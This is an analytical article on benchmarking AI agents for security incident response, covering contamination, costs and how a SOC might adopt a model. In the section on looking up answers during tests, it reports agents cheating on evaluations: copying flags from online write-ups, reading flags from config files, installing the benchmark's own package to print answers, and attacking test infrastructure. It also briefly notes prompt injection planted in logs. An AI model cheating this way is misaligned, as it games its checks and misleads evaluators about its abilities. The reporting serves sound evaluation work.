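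These comparisons depend on the cutoffs, which Lin and colleagues took from OpenAI's list of models and a marketing company's blog. Jajodia and colleagues give nearly the same dates for GPT-4o (30 September 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024). GPT-4's cutoff is more doubtful because OpenAI's pages conflict and Lin and colleagues don't say which snapshot they used.

Two machines came out before April 2023, none between then and October 2023, seven more by April 2024 and another three by July 2024. An error in GPT-4's cutoff date therefore wouldn't change which machines came out before it, as long as the true date is between April and October 2023. If the cutoff was December 2023, as OpenAI's page states, GPT-4's training data could include some machines that GPT-4o's couldn't, and contamination would be an even weaker explanation for GPT-4o's lead.

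An earlier cutoff would make the comparison harder to interpret, because GPT-4o might then have seen two machines that GPT-4 hadn't. But GPT-4o completed six more sub-tasks than GPT-4 in each of the three difficulty tiers, and two machines can belong to at most two tiers. At least six of the 18 extra sub-tasks would therefore come from a tier whose machines neither model could have seen.

A model may not have seen a machine released before its training cutoff, and it may have seen one released afterward. Jajodia and colleagues cite developers' guidance that a model's knowledge ends at its cutoff unless tools or later fine-tuning add to it. The GPT-4o snapshot dates from August 2024, after all 12 machines had been released, so its fine-tuning data could in principle have included a write-up of one.

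The dates also don't show whether a model's training data covered similar attacks, because a machine from 2024 can contain the same miner and cron job that security companies had described years earlier. Lin and colleagues give only the number of machines on each side of the cutoff, so readers can't make the more useful check of comparing a model's score on older machines with its score on newer ones.

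### Tasks newer than the cutoff

Jajodia and colleagues came closer to that comparison. The larger of their two sets of newer exercises contains seven network incidents that are newer than the cutoffs of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main SIABench dataset has eight older network incidents with a similar mix of difficulty labels:

| Model | Older network incidents | Newer network incidents | Change |
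|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 37.5% | −13.1 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.6% | 60.7% | −7.9 points |

(These are averages per incident.)

Claude leads on both sets, and Jajodia and colleagues conclude that contamination had little influence. But both models scored lower on the newer incidents, and contamination could have raised their scores on the older ones by a similar amount without changing the ranking. The newer incidents also kept their original wording, which tends to reveal more of the answer, so the drop might have been larger with neutral wording.

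The 13-point fall between the old set and the new one might equally come from harder incidents. GPT-4o scored about twice as high on the smaller set of newer exercises as on these seven. Both sets are newer than its training cutoff, so contamination can't explain that difference. Since scores can differ this much without contamination, the 13-point fall is weak evidence of it.

The comparison between the models is more informative, because harder incidents should lower both models' scores. Claude led by 18 points on the older incidents and 23 on the newer ones. Contamination should have inflated its lead on the older ones, because its later cutoff gave it more opportunity to see them. Seven incidents are too few to be sure, but these results are not evidence that Claude was ahead because it had seen the solutions in training.

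A new incident can also be a familiar one. One of the seven incidents involved CVE-2024-4577, a PHP flaw catalogued in 2024. Claude answered eight of its nine questions correctly and GPT-4o answered five, each model's best result on any of the seven. Much of an investigation, such as finding the attacker's address and the downloaded files, is probably similar whatever the flaw.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents on attacking tasks by entering them in five capture-the-flag contests while the contests were running. All the agents shared one team account, and a program between them and the contest server forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents barely affected the contest. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on a public benchmark built from contests held between 2017 and 2023. The difference is consistent with contamination,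 but the live contests may also have been harder.

Incident response has no regular contests of this kind, so benchmark builders have to wait for training platforms to publish new exercises. The wait gets longer with each new model. Jajodia and colleagues left Claude 4.5 Sonnet out of their test because its training cutoff was July 2025 and too few newer exercises had verified answers.

### Rewording and renaming

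Another approach is to disguise old tasks. To remove words that might prompt a model to recall a write-up, Jajodia and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash paraphrase each incident description. They replaced the names of companies and employees with phrases like "an employee", and gave files neutral names, so `lala.pcap` became `capture.pcap`.

Disguising a task's names takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't change the evidence inside the files. A model that has read a write-up can still recognise the attacker's address or the name of a malicious program as soon as it opens the recording. The disguise can also fail without anyone noticing, so a tester should run the same model on the original and disguised versions. A higher score on the original would suggest that the names had helped the model remember.

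Changing the answers is a stronger test. In a text log, a script can replace the attacker's address and shift all the times by three days. A model that then reports the old address must have remembered it. Such changes are much harder to make in a copy of a computer's memory, where the same address may appear in many places and formats, and a mistake would leave contradictory evidence.

### Asking the questions without the evidence

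Lin and colleagues asked the models what they knew about particular cases. Jajodia and colleagues did the same, supplying the name of the incident, the platform and the original questions. A detailed, correct reply would be strong evidence of contamination, but a poor reply proves little, because a model may fail to recall a write-up when asked and still recognise the case when it sees the files. Lin and colleagues also read IRCopilot's reasoning steps and found no sign of prior knowledge. This check would catch a model that gives the answer immediately, but could miss one that remembers the answer and proposes sensible steps towards it.

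Kassianik and colleagues' method is better because it produces a score. They gave six models the 31 BOTS questions with no logs or tools, first with each question on its own and then with the official answers to earlier questions. The last column shows the score in a normal investigation, where the models also received answers to earlier questions for 23 of the 31.

| Model | Questions only | With earlier answers | Full investigation |
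|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

With the earlier answers but no logs, GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than four-fifths of its full score. Opus 4.8 and Terra finished less than two points apart in the full investigation, but Terra must have earned roughly 53 points from the evidence and Opus at least 19. The full scores therefore don't show which is the better investigator. Neither do the points earned from the evidence, since Opus might have found the same answers in the logs if it hadn't already known them.

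Kassianik and colleagues say the results are consistent with contamination but don't show how it happened. Some answers may be easy to guess. Judging by the three lower scores, guessing accounts for perhaps 13–18%, so most of the other models' 50–55% would come from memory. But a model trained not to answer without evidence would also score low, even if every write-up had been in its training data.

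The test needs no new tasks and costs very little, so anyone who builds a public benchmark should run it. They can then publish a second score covering only the questions that no tested model could answer without the evidence. The models used to select those questions should not be among the ones being ranked, as with difficulty tiers based on models' results.

### Private tasks

Keeping tasks secret prevents most contamination. The security company Irregular keeps a private set of offensive-security challenges written by experts. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models of the time scored near zero on the hard private challenges until mid-2025 and about 60% by late 2025. On Cybench, which is public, top scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Memorisation is probably not the only reason for the rise on Cybench,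 because scores also rose on the private challenges.

Irregular's results don't show how much of the change in scores came from the models, because its harness also changed over the same period. As with SIR-Bench, outsiders can't check the tasks or repeat the test, because Irregular publishes only overall figures.

Secret tasks can also leak during testing. To test a commercial model, the tester has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, and a developer that trains on its customers' requests could train on them. Kassianik and colleagues mention this as a risk to guard against. A tester can ask for a contract that forbids training on the data, and can replace some of the tasks every year.

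### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with internet access can find a write-up that wasn't in its training data, even when the task is newer than the model, so comparing dates won't catch this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it "solution contamination" and in late 2025 searched its old test logs for it. On Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using an online solution and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a write-up, searched the page for the letters that begin each flag in that contest, and submitted the result. CAISI also found that agents had taken a flag from a configuration file left within their reach.

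Lee and colleagues found many more cases of cheating when they gave an agent a web search tool and a prompt telling it to search first. Its success rate on the public benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, but the logs contained 63 cases where it copied the flag and eight where it used a write-up. For the Insayne challenge, it installed the benchmark's own Python package and printed the correct flag.

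If their three models each attempted all 180 challenges, those percentages correspond to 68 and 130 solved challenges, a gain of 62. The 71 lookups could therefore account for the whole gain. The agent would probably have solved some of the looked-up challenges anyway, so searching for general information may also have helped, but the headline figures can't show whether it did.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested sometimes broke the rules of cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates include other kinds of cheating, such as guessing solutions and attacking the test's infrastructure. CAISI says successful cheating is relatively rare on most of its benchmarks but attempts are much more common,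 so the two findings are compatible.

Blocking web access prevents most lookups of published solutions, but it also removes part of the job, because analysts routinely search for file names, error messages and suspicious addresses. Kassianik and colleagues allowed up to five web searches per question and filtered out pages whose keywords suggested a write-up of the exercise, though such a filter can miss a page that discusses the case in other words. SIABench's agent normally needs internet access to install extra software, so it could also reach the published solutions. Anyone who repeats that test should install the tools in advance and disconnect the agent from the internet.

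Lee and colleagues told two models to rely only on their own reasoning and to use no prior knowledge of the challenge. The success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, which the researchers attribute largely to contamination. But a prompt can't make a model forget anything, and this one may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge. The difference is also only 14 solved challenges out of 360 attempts, so chance could explain much of it.

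*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to see. A test's builder could put one in the folder that holds the answer key, for example. If the value appears in the agent's output, the agent has accessed something it shouldn't have, and the tester should discard the score. The paper also suggests telling an agent to cheat on purpose before the real test, to find ways the test can be cheated. A canary can't reveal that an agent has read a write-up on someone else's website, because the builder can't add anything to that page.

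The most reliable check is to read the agent's logs. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that statistical tests for contamination assess a benchmark as a whole and can't show whether a model worked out a particular solution itself. A log often can show this. In an incident task, the tester can search the log for the first appearance of the correct answer. If the model names the attacker's address before any tool has displayed it, the model either remembered it or guessed. CAISI warns that reading only a few logs may miss rare behaviour and recommends using AI tools to search all of them. In its own study, people confirmed each case the tool flagged.

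### Should knowledge of famous attacks count?

Contamination makes a score misleading, but coverage is harder to judge. A SOC doesn't mind where a correct answer comes from if the model will also get the next one right, and knowledge of past attacks helps with that because attackers constantly reuse methods. If a model does well on Wang and colleagues' realistic scenarios because it has read a lot about miners and stolen SSH keys, a SOC can use that knowledge, and we would give an experienced analyst credit for it.

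What a model learned about an attack in training may help only if many people have written about it. A company's own software, log formats and account names don't appear in any training set. Even with a famous flaw, public knowledge may cover only part of the work. Articles about Log4j explain how attackers exploit it, but not what a particular attacker left on a particular server. On the Log4j server, the 23 models scored an average of 18 points above their overall average for detection, but only 9 points above their overall average for planning. GPT-5.5 scored 96.5% for detection there and 33.3% for planning, slightly below its own planning average of 36.0%.

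Familiarity with an attack could also mislead a model. If it recognises the miner name kswapd0, it might list the places where the Outlaw malware normally hides and miss a different one that this attacker chose. A good test would include a few incidents that resemble a well-known attack but differ in one important detail.

Coverage may also explain some of the progress between releases. Wang and colleagues' results include ten pairs of successive models that can be compared on every server. On average, detection rose by about 4 points on the Log4j server and by about 16 points, the largest rise on any of the ten servers, on the one with a self-spreading package for npm, the main library of JavaScript software. Attacks of this kind drew wide attention only in late 2025, so the newer models' training data may have included accounts of them that the older models' data lacked.

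But the npm server was also one of the hardest, which left more room to improve. Detection on another hard server, where the attacker used older flaws, rose about 12 points. The npm average also depends heavily on DeepSeek, which gained 44 points. The pattern is therefore only a hint, but a builder could follow up by publishing separate scores for long-known attacks and attacks newer than the model's cutoff.

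### Can retrieval fill the gaps?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, which can supply facts the model lacks. Lin and colleagues tried this with IRCopilot and report that it slowed the system and increased overhead without the performance gains they expected, but they give no figures. They left it out, so their harness adds nothing to the models' knowledge of attacks.

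The stored-key question suggests one reason retrieval might help less than expected. A list of Windows events would have contained the right number, but the models were already confident in a wrong one. A system that searches only when the model requests it won't correct that kind of mistake. IRCopilot could search before every command instead, but that would add to the delay and cost that Lin and colleagues complained about.

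More searching doesn't reliably help either. In Kassianik and colleagues' full investigations, doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget raised its tool calls from 4,450 to 4,938 but its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 calls, although its memory of the exercise may have reduced the number it needed. Most of these calls searched the company's logs rather than retrieving general facts, so the result is only indirectly relevant.

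The evidence for written procedures is better. Wang and colleagues gave their agents a routine that contained no facts about the test servers, and GPT-5.4 Pro's planning score still rose by 45 points on the Jenkins server and 52 on the miner server. This suggests that many planning failures come from skipped steps rather than missing facts about the attack.

A fair test of retrieval would use incidents newer than the models' training cutoffs and a fixed offline library of general documents, such as Windows event lists and reports on other attacks. The library would exclude every write-up of the test incidents. Each model would work on the incidents with this library, with an equally large library of irrelevant documents, and with no library. If only the relevant library helps, the benefit comes from the facts it contains.

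### A design that separates the causes

To find out why a new model beats an old one, a tester can run both on three groups of incidents:

- **Original incidents**, published after the old model's cutoff but before the new model's. Only the new model could have seen them.
- **Rebuilt incidents**, in which the tester repeats the same attacks on fresh servers with different names, addresses and times. No write-up gives the correct answers.
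- **New incidents**, with kinds of attack that became known only after both cutoffs.

Both models should use the same harness, with no internet access. The following scores are invented to show how to read the results:

| Model (invented scores) | Original | Rebuilt | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| New model | 75% | 68% | 62% |
| Gain | 25 points | 19 points | 14 points |

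The old model has seen none of the incidents, so its nearly equal scores suggest that the three groups are about equally hard. The new model's gain falls by 6 points when the tester rebuilds the incidents, so those points probably came from contamination. The gain falls by another 5 points on the new attacks, and those points probably came from better coverage of recent attacks in its training data. The remaining 14 points come from improvements that carry over to unfamiliar attacks, such as better planning or broader knowledge of operating systems.

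Builders can realistically rebuild incidents if they kept the attack scripts, as Wang and colleagues' method requires, but not if they borrowed practice machines. Sample size is a harder problem. If each incident is scored only as solved or unsolved and the results are independent, a tester would need about 1,000 incidents per group for a 6-point effect to be statistically significant. Pairing each original incident with its rebuilt version would reduce that number, as would scoring sub-tasks. A few dozen incidents can still reveal a large effect, such as a new model scoring 30 points lower on rebuilt incidents while the old model's score stays about the same.

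## What a score says about handling a real incident

A newer model can beat an older one on incidents that neither has seen and still be the wrong choice for a SOC, because benchmarks leave out several things that make real incidents difficult:

| In a real incident | In the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Most alerts are harmless | Between 41% and 100% of cases are attacks |
| Some logs are missing, or the attacker deleted them | The evidence is usually intact |
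| Nobody knows at first how many machines the attacker reached | The task supplies the right machine or files |
| The business has to keep running | A bad repair plan costs marks, not money |
| The attacker may still be active | The attack is over |
| Some actions are irreversible | The tester can start again from a copy |

### Most alerts are harmless

Most alerts from intrusion detection systems are false, as Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, point out. Two benchmarks test whether an agent can dismiss them. The first four rows below combine both traffic datasets that Jajodia and colleagues used for SIABench, and the last row is from SIR-Bench:

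| Agent | Attacks recognised | False alarms dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 (95%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 of 55 (98%) | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 (93%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 of 55 (85%) | 46 of 80 (58%) |
| Amazon's agent | 461 of 475 (97%) | 234 of 319 (73%) |

Amazon's agent isn't necessarily worse than GPT-5, because the tests differ. In SIABench, the agent being tested gets a short recording of the network traffic behind the alert, which is usually enough to answer the question. Amazon's agent had to search cloud logs that sometimes didn't contain the answer.

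The 73% figure may also be too high. Begimher and colleagues report 85 unnecessary escalations, but their rates for the four attack types imply about 100. The higher count would lower the share of false alarms dismissed to 69%, just below the 70–80% they give for experienced human analysts. They took the human range from SOC operational data and don't report a test in which people and the agent handled the same alerts.

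These percentages look very different once harmless alerts dominate. Let D be the share of attacks that an agent recognises, F the share of false alarms that it escalates, and b the share of all alerts that are real attacks. Then:

Share of escalated alerts that are real = D × b / (D × b + F × (1 − b))

In SIR-Bench, 60% of the alerts are real, and so are 84% of the alerts that Amazon's agent escalates. If a SOC got 10,000 alerts and only 100 were real, an agent with the same detection and false-alarm rates would escalate 97 attacks and about 2,640 false alarms, so less than 4% of the escalated alerts would be real. The agent would still remove almost three-quarters of the alerts from the analysts' queue, but it would miss three attacks. Whether that is better than having analysts review all 10,000 alerts depends on how many attacks they would miss.

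GPT-5 raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 80 harmless cases. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 4%, which would mean up to 400 false alarms in the same SOC. A benchmark needs several hundred harmless alerts to measure the low error rates that matter here.

### When the logs are missing

Jajodia and colleagues assume that the evidence is intact and accessible. Wang and colleagues list removing traces as an attacker technique on only one of their ten servers, the Log4j server, which was also the easiest. So neither benchmark shows much about how well a model performs when an attacker has wiped the logs.

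Begimher and colleagues tested this partly by accident, because Amazon's cloud log doesn't record what happens inside a server. This gap matters most in cases about malicious files, where the agent recognised 96% of the real attacks but also escalated 52% of the false alarms. It seems to have tended to call activity an attack when evidence was scarce. That is safer than missing attacks, but it gives the analyst an alarming conclusion with little evidence to support it.

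An agent should be able to report that it is uncertain. In the workflow by Eilertsen and colleagues, the model can call an alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or ask for another round of investigation. A SOC can do more with "uncertain, because there are no process logs for this server" than with a guess. To test this, a benchmark builder could remove one log source from a task and check whether the agent notices what is missing and becomes less confident.

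### Silent traces and unfinished repairs

An alert gives an agent a place to start, but many of an attacker's changes don't trigger one. The table averages the results of the 23 models that Wang and colleagues tested. It also includes the conventional scanner, which only detects problems:

| What the model had to handle | Scanner: detection | Models: detection | Models: repair planning |
|---|---|---|---|
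| Malicious files, processes and connections | 43.6% | 75.4% | 46.7% |
| Persistence | 2.1% | 58.8% | 36.7% |
| Unsafe settings | 20.7% | 69.1% | 55.3% |
| Software vulnerabilities | 50.0% | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| Quality of the investigation and response | Not scored | 59.9% | 31.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two rows to how visible the traces are. A running miner sets off alerts, but an SSH key or a startup script on the disk does not, and the models rarely searched the whole machine for such things. The two rows only roughly separate traces that set off alerts from those that don't, since one alert on the miner server concerned the attacker's cron job. A benchmark builder could measure the difference directly by recording whether the trace at each checkpoint set off an alert.

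Only some models have this weakness. GPT-5.4 scored 69.9% on malicious files, processes and connections but 47.6% on persistence, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored 78.3% and 76.4%. The persistence score is therefore more useful than the overall score to a SOC that cares about silent traces.

The gap between detection and planning scores ranges from 8.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 34.7 for GPT-5.5. It also depends on the type of problem. The average planning score is 80% of the detection score for unsafe settings and software vulnerabilities, which have standard fixes such as installing an update or closing an exposed service. It is only 62% for the attacker's files and persistence mechanisms.

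The 62% is the same for both kinds of trace, though this comparison is approximate because some checkpoints have no planning score. This suggests that the models plan repairs for persistence about as well as for malicious files once they have found the problem. If so, better searching should improve the repair plans too. Consistent with this, the written investigation routine raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence by 20 points and its planning for persistence by 26, from 49% to 75%.

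The last row includes whether the model planned to check that its repairs worked and considered their effect on the business. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50% for planning here. These scores are the most direct evidence of how the models handle business constraints, and they suggest that a person who knows what the server does should review the plan before anyone carries it out.

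### An unknown number of machines and an active attacker

In SecRespond, the agent knows from the start which server the attacker broke into. In the miner case described earlier, the malware also guesses passwords on neighbouring machines, so the SOC would have to decide which other machines to examine and when to stop. A model could score 100% on the original server without suggesting that anyone check the others.

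A test on a copied disk also has no attacker reacting to the investigation. A real attacker who notices it might delete logs, switch to another server or start encrypting files. An attacker who expects an agent to read the logs could put instructions for the agent in them, for example as the username in a failed login. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Begimher and colleagues plan to test for it in future.

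The order of actions matters more during a live attack than in a written test, because some actions destroy evidence or give the attacker time. Restarting the server is a good way to see whether the miner comes back, but it also erases the memory, which may hold the only copy of a malicious program. A written plan graded against a checklist can lose a mark for restarting before the memory is copied, but the grade doesn't measure how much harm that mistake would have done.

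### Five machines that real attackers had compromised

Lin and colleagues came closest to real incidents when they ran GPT-4o in the IRCopilot harness on five machines that real attackers had broken into:

| Machine | System | Sub-tasks | Successful runs | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlogin | Windows | 3 | 4 of 5 | $0.66 |
| algo | Linux | 4 | 3 of 5 | $0.51 |
| kswapd0 | Linux | 3 | 5 of 5 | $0.25 |
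| Cryptojacking 1 | Linux | 5 | 2 of 5 | $0.90 |
| Cryptojacking 2 | Linux | 6 | 4 of 5 | $0.61 |

On the five real machines, GPT-4o succeeded in 18 of 25 runs (72%), the same rate as on the 12 practice machines. But the practice machines average 10.8 sub-tasks and the real ones 4.2. If the sub-tasks were equally hard, GPT-4o should have succeeded more often on the real machines. The sub-tasks on the real machines were therefore probably harder, although five machines are too few to be sure.

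The test also gave the model several advantages it wouldn't have in a SOC. The attacks were over, somebody had already worked out what to ask, and a person typed the commands. The machines came from a public training platform, so the model may have seen solutions. The results show that GPT-4o could answer some questions about real attacks, but they don't show that it could have led the response.

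### A trial with Google's analysts

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied analysts at Google and 50 of the company's incidents. They examined the last step of the job, the summary that an analyst writes for managers, auditors and lawyers after an investigation. All 18 analysts were experienced, and 12 had worked on security incidents for more than ten years.

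The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash everything in each incident's file except the final summary and had it write one. Analysts then compared the model's summary with the human-written original, without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). For malware incidents, the figure was 79%.

Factual errors made the biggest difference. Analysts noted them in 42% of the model's summaries and 4% of the human ones. One of the model's summaries implied that the defences had blocked the malware before it could run, although its first stage had run. A manager who read that might decide that the machine needed no further checks. Both the model's summaries and the human ones often lacked details. Analysts complained about missing details in 35% of the model's summaries, but in 41% of the comparisons they praised the model's summary for including something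 useful, often a detail missing from the human version.

The file already contained all the necessary facts, so this task was easier than investigating. But Gemini 1.5 Flash is long out of date, and its error rate is a poor guide to current models. The study is more useful as a design that a SOC can copy, because it used the team's own incidents and standards.

In a second experiment, the analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts. In 150 comparisons, two other analysts preferred the edited version 116 times and the original human summary 17 times. This is weaker evidence for using models as assistants than it appears, because analysts wrote the original summaries during ordinary work but edited the drafts in a study about writing good summaries. Comparing the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that participants wrote from scratch during the study would have been fairer. Without that comparison,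 we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the extra care.

The evidence that drafts save time is weaker. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.208). Analysts had to read up on each incident first, which may have hidden a real saving. Of the 13 who answered a survey, seven preferred to work with a draft and five preferred to work alone. One complaint was that checking a bad draft took longer than writing a good summary.

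### Who ran the test

Much of this evidence comes from companies that tested their own products. Kramer and colleagues mostly work at Google and tested a Google model. Begimher and colleagues tested Amazon's agent on Amazon's benchmark, which outsiders can't yet inspect. Wang and colleagues work mainly at Alibaba, and the 23 models they tested include Alibaba's Qwen. They drew their investigation routine from a product that customers already use, but they report benchmark scores, not the outcomes of those customers' incidents.

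A company's results can be right even when it has an interest in them. Google's study reported unflattering results for its own model working alone, and Alibaba's researchers ranked a competitor first. But Amazon's 97% detection rate should count as a vendor's claim until somebody else can repeat the test. Jajodia and colleagues, who work at a Canadian university and Canada's defence research agency, are more independent of the companies whose models they tested.

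When a vendor says its agent shortens incidents, a SOC can ask who chose the incidents, whether analysts handled similar ones without the agent over the same period, and whether the reported time includes checking the agent's work. If the vendor only compares this year with last year, the improvement could have come from new staff or fewer attacks.

### Time and cost

A higher score is not always worth the extra expense. In the IRCopilot harness, o1 completed only one more sub-task than GPT-4o but cost about eight times as much. It also took 2 hours and 36 minutes to produce its responses for the 12 practice machines, compared with 35 minutes for GPT-4o, excluding the time spent running the commands.

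Prices per word of output are a poor guide to the cost of an investigation because some models need far more steps. Kassianik and colleagues recorded what each model spent on the 31 BOTS questions, with three attempts at each:

| Model | Share of points | Tool calls | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 603 | $28.80 | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 1,567 | $33.66 | $3.55 |
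| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 1,481 | $56.42 | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.8% | 3,363 | $71.82 | $8.96 |

Opus was both the cheapest and the best model here, at about 31 cents per attempt at a question, although it may have saved some steps by remembering the exercise. That cost excludes the time analysts spend checking the answers, and even five minutes of an analyst's time would usually cost much more than 31 cents. For most SOCs, unnecessary escalations are therefore likely to cost more than the model does.

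Scores can also change after a SOC has chosen a model. When Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test after OpenAI verified their account, GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 92.1% to 77.9%, Sol from 91.4% to 78.8% and Luna from 83.7% to 71.2%. They don't know whether the account's new status, a change in OpenAI's service or something else caused the drops.

In *Choose your fighter*, Bianco (2026) describes how Cisco's security researchers compared such costs across 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting. They added up the cost of every attempt, including failures and retries, and divided the total by the number of usable results. They also measured how far a model's worst result fell below its median, because an occasional very bad answer can do more harm in a SOC than a slightly lower average. More reasoning often raised the cost without improving the result, and sometimes lowered the score.

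The costing method is worth copying, but the task is less convincing. The models had to judge whether a set of logs was real or artificial, and the logs were always artificial. A model that called every set of logs artificial would therefore do very well. Bianco could have ruled this out by including some real logs.

### Benchmarks as a screening test

SentinelLABS argues that benchmarks measure tasks instead of workflows. Analysts in a security operations center (SOC) work through a queue of alerts, connect related ones, ask colleagues for help and decide what to leave for later. In the four benchmarks SentinelLABS reviewed, somebody has already selected the evidence and a wrong answer has no consequences. None of the benchmarks measures how long it takes to detect or contain an incident, or to repair the damage.

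The 2026 benchmarks address part of this criticism. SecRespond's agents have to find their own evidence and lose marks for inventing things, and SIR-Bench includes hundreds of false alarms. But both give the agent one case at a time, and neither measures time to containment. Even the "live" tasks that Jajodia and colleagues used to check SIABench are training exercises still open on their platforms, not incidents in progress.

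Benchmarks are useful for ruling models out. A model that fails when given complete evidence and the right questions will probably do worse without them. GPT-4o mini escalated 34 of 80 false alarms in SIABench, so a SOC can reject it without asking analysts to test it. Rankings also seem to carry over to some extent, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 both outperformed GPT-4o on newer exercises as well as on the main dataset.

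The opposite inference is much weaker, because none of these teams reports how an agent's benchmark score relates to its results in a working SOC. Screening can also reject a good model if the harness doesn't suit it, as GPT-5.4's improvement with the written routine shows. A SOC should therefore use benchmarks to choose two or three candidates and allow for error in scores near the cut-off.

### Deciding whether to adopt a newer model

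A SOC's own closed incidents are the best material for the next test. They contain its software, its log formats and its gaps in monitoring, and a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The following procedure compares the model in use with a possible replacement:

1. **Check that the data may leave the organisation.** Kramer and colleagues couldn't test models from other companies because the incident files were too sensitive. The best model on a leaderboard may be unavailable for the same reason.
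2. **Choose the cases at random within each type**, including false alarms. Give the models only the logs that existed when the alert arrived, and remove the analysts' notes and conclusions.
3. **Add some staged attacks.** Closed incidents contain only what the team found, so they can't show whether a model would find what the team missed. With a staged attack, the SOC knows every trace.
4. **Decide in advance what would rule the new model out**, such as more missed intrusions or any plan that deletes business data.
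5. **Run both models in the same harness**, with the same tools and limits. Repeat some cases to see how much the results vary, and include failed runs in the cost.
6. **Have two analysts judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them.** If a model disagrees with the original verdict, they should reopen the case, because the team may have been wrong.
7. **Count missed intrusions, false alarms, harmful actions, time and cost separately.** A combined score could hide a dangerous repair behind a large number of correctly dismissed alerts.
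8. **Try the new model under supervision.** Assign new alerts to the two models at random and have an analyst approve every action. Measure the analysts' total time, including the time they spend checking.

Suppose a SOC follows these steps with 60 intrusions and 240 false alarms. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented results | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed intrusions (of 60) | 6 | 3 |
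| False alarms escalated (of 240) | 48 | 24 |
| Intrusions with a harmful action in the plan (of 60) | 1 | 4 |
| Median time to a verdict | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Cost per case, including failed runs | $0.40 | $1.10 |

Judged by correct verdicts alone, the new model wins by 91% to 82%. The separate counts lead to a more cautious decision.

The drop in false alarms is convincing. If the new model dismissed 32 false alarms that the old one had escalated, and escalated eight that the old one had dismissed, equally good models would be very unlikely to produce a split that uneven. The drop in missed intrusions is much less certain. If the new model caught five intrusions that the old one missed, and missed two that the old one caught, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

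The SOC deliberately included many intrusions in its sample, so it has to adjust the results to its normal workload. Suppose it gets 2,000 alerts a month and 20 of them are real. The new model would escalate about 198 false alarms instead of 396. If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each, that saves about 50 hours a month, or about $3,000 at $60 an hour. The new model would cost $1,400 more.

The new model's four harmful plans are a reason not to let it make repairs by itself. One of them might shut down a database that the company's website needs. The difference between the older model's one harmful plan and the new model's four could be chance, but even a model with no harmful plans in 60 intrusions could have a true rate of about 5%. At 20 intrusions a month, that would be about one harmful plan a month.

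The extra five minutes matter little for a cryptominer but could matter a lot for ransomware, which can encrypt many files in that time. The SOC could keep its existing rule that cuts a machine off the network as soon as mass encryption starts, so containment doesn't have to wait for either model.

The SOC could therefore reasonably move the new model to a supervised trial for sorting alerts, with an analyst approving every repair. A one-month trial would include only about ten intrusions per model, far too few to show which model misses more. The trial can show whether the analysts save 50 hours and whether they keep reading the reports carefully once most reports are right. If the SOC then adopts the new model, it should rerun a fixed set of the old cases every month, because the provider may change the service without changing the model's name.
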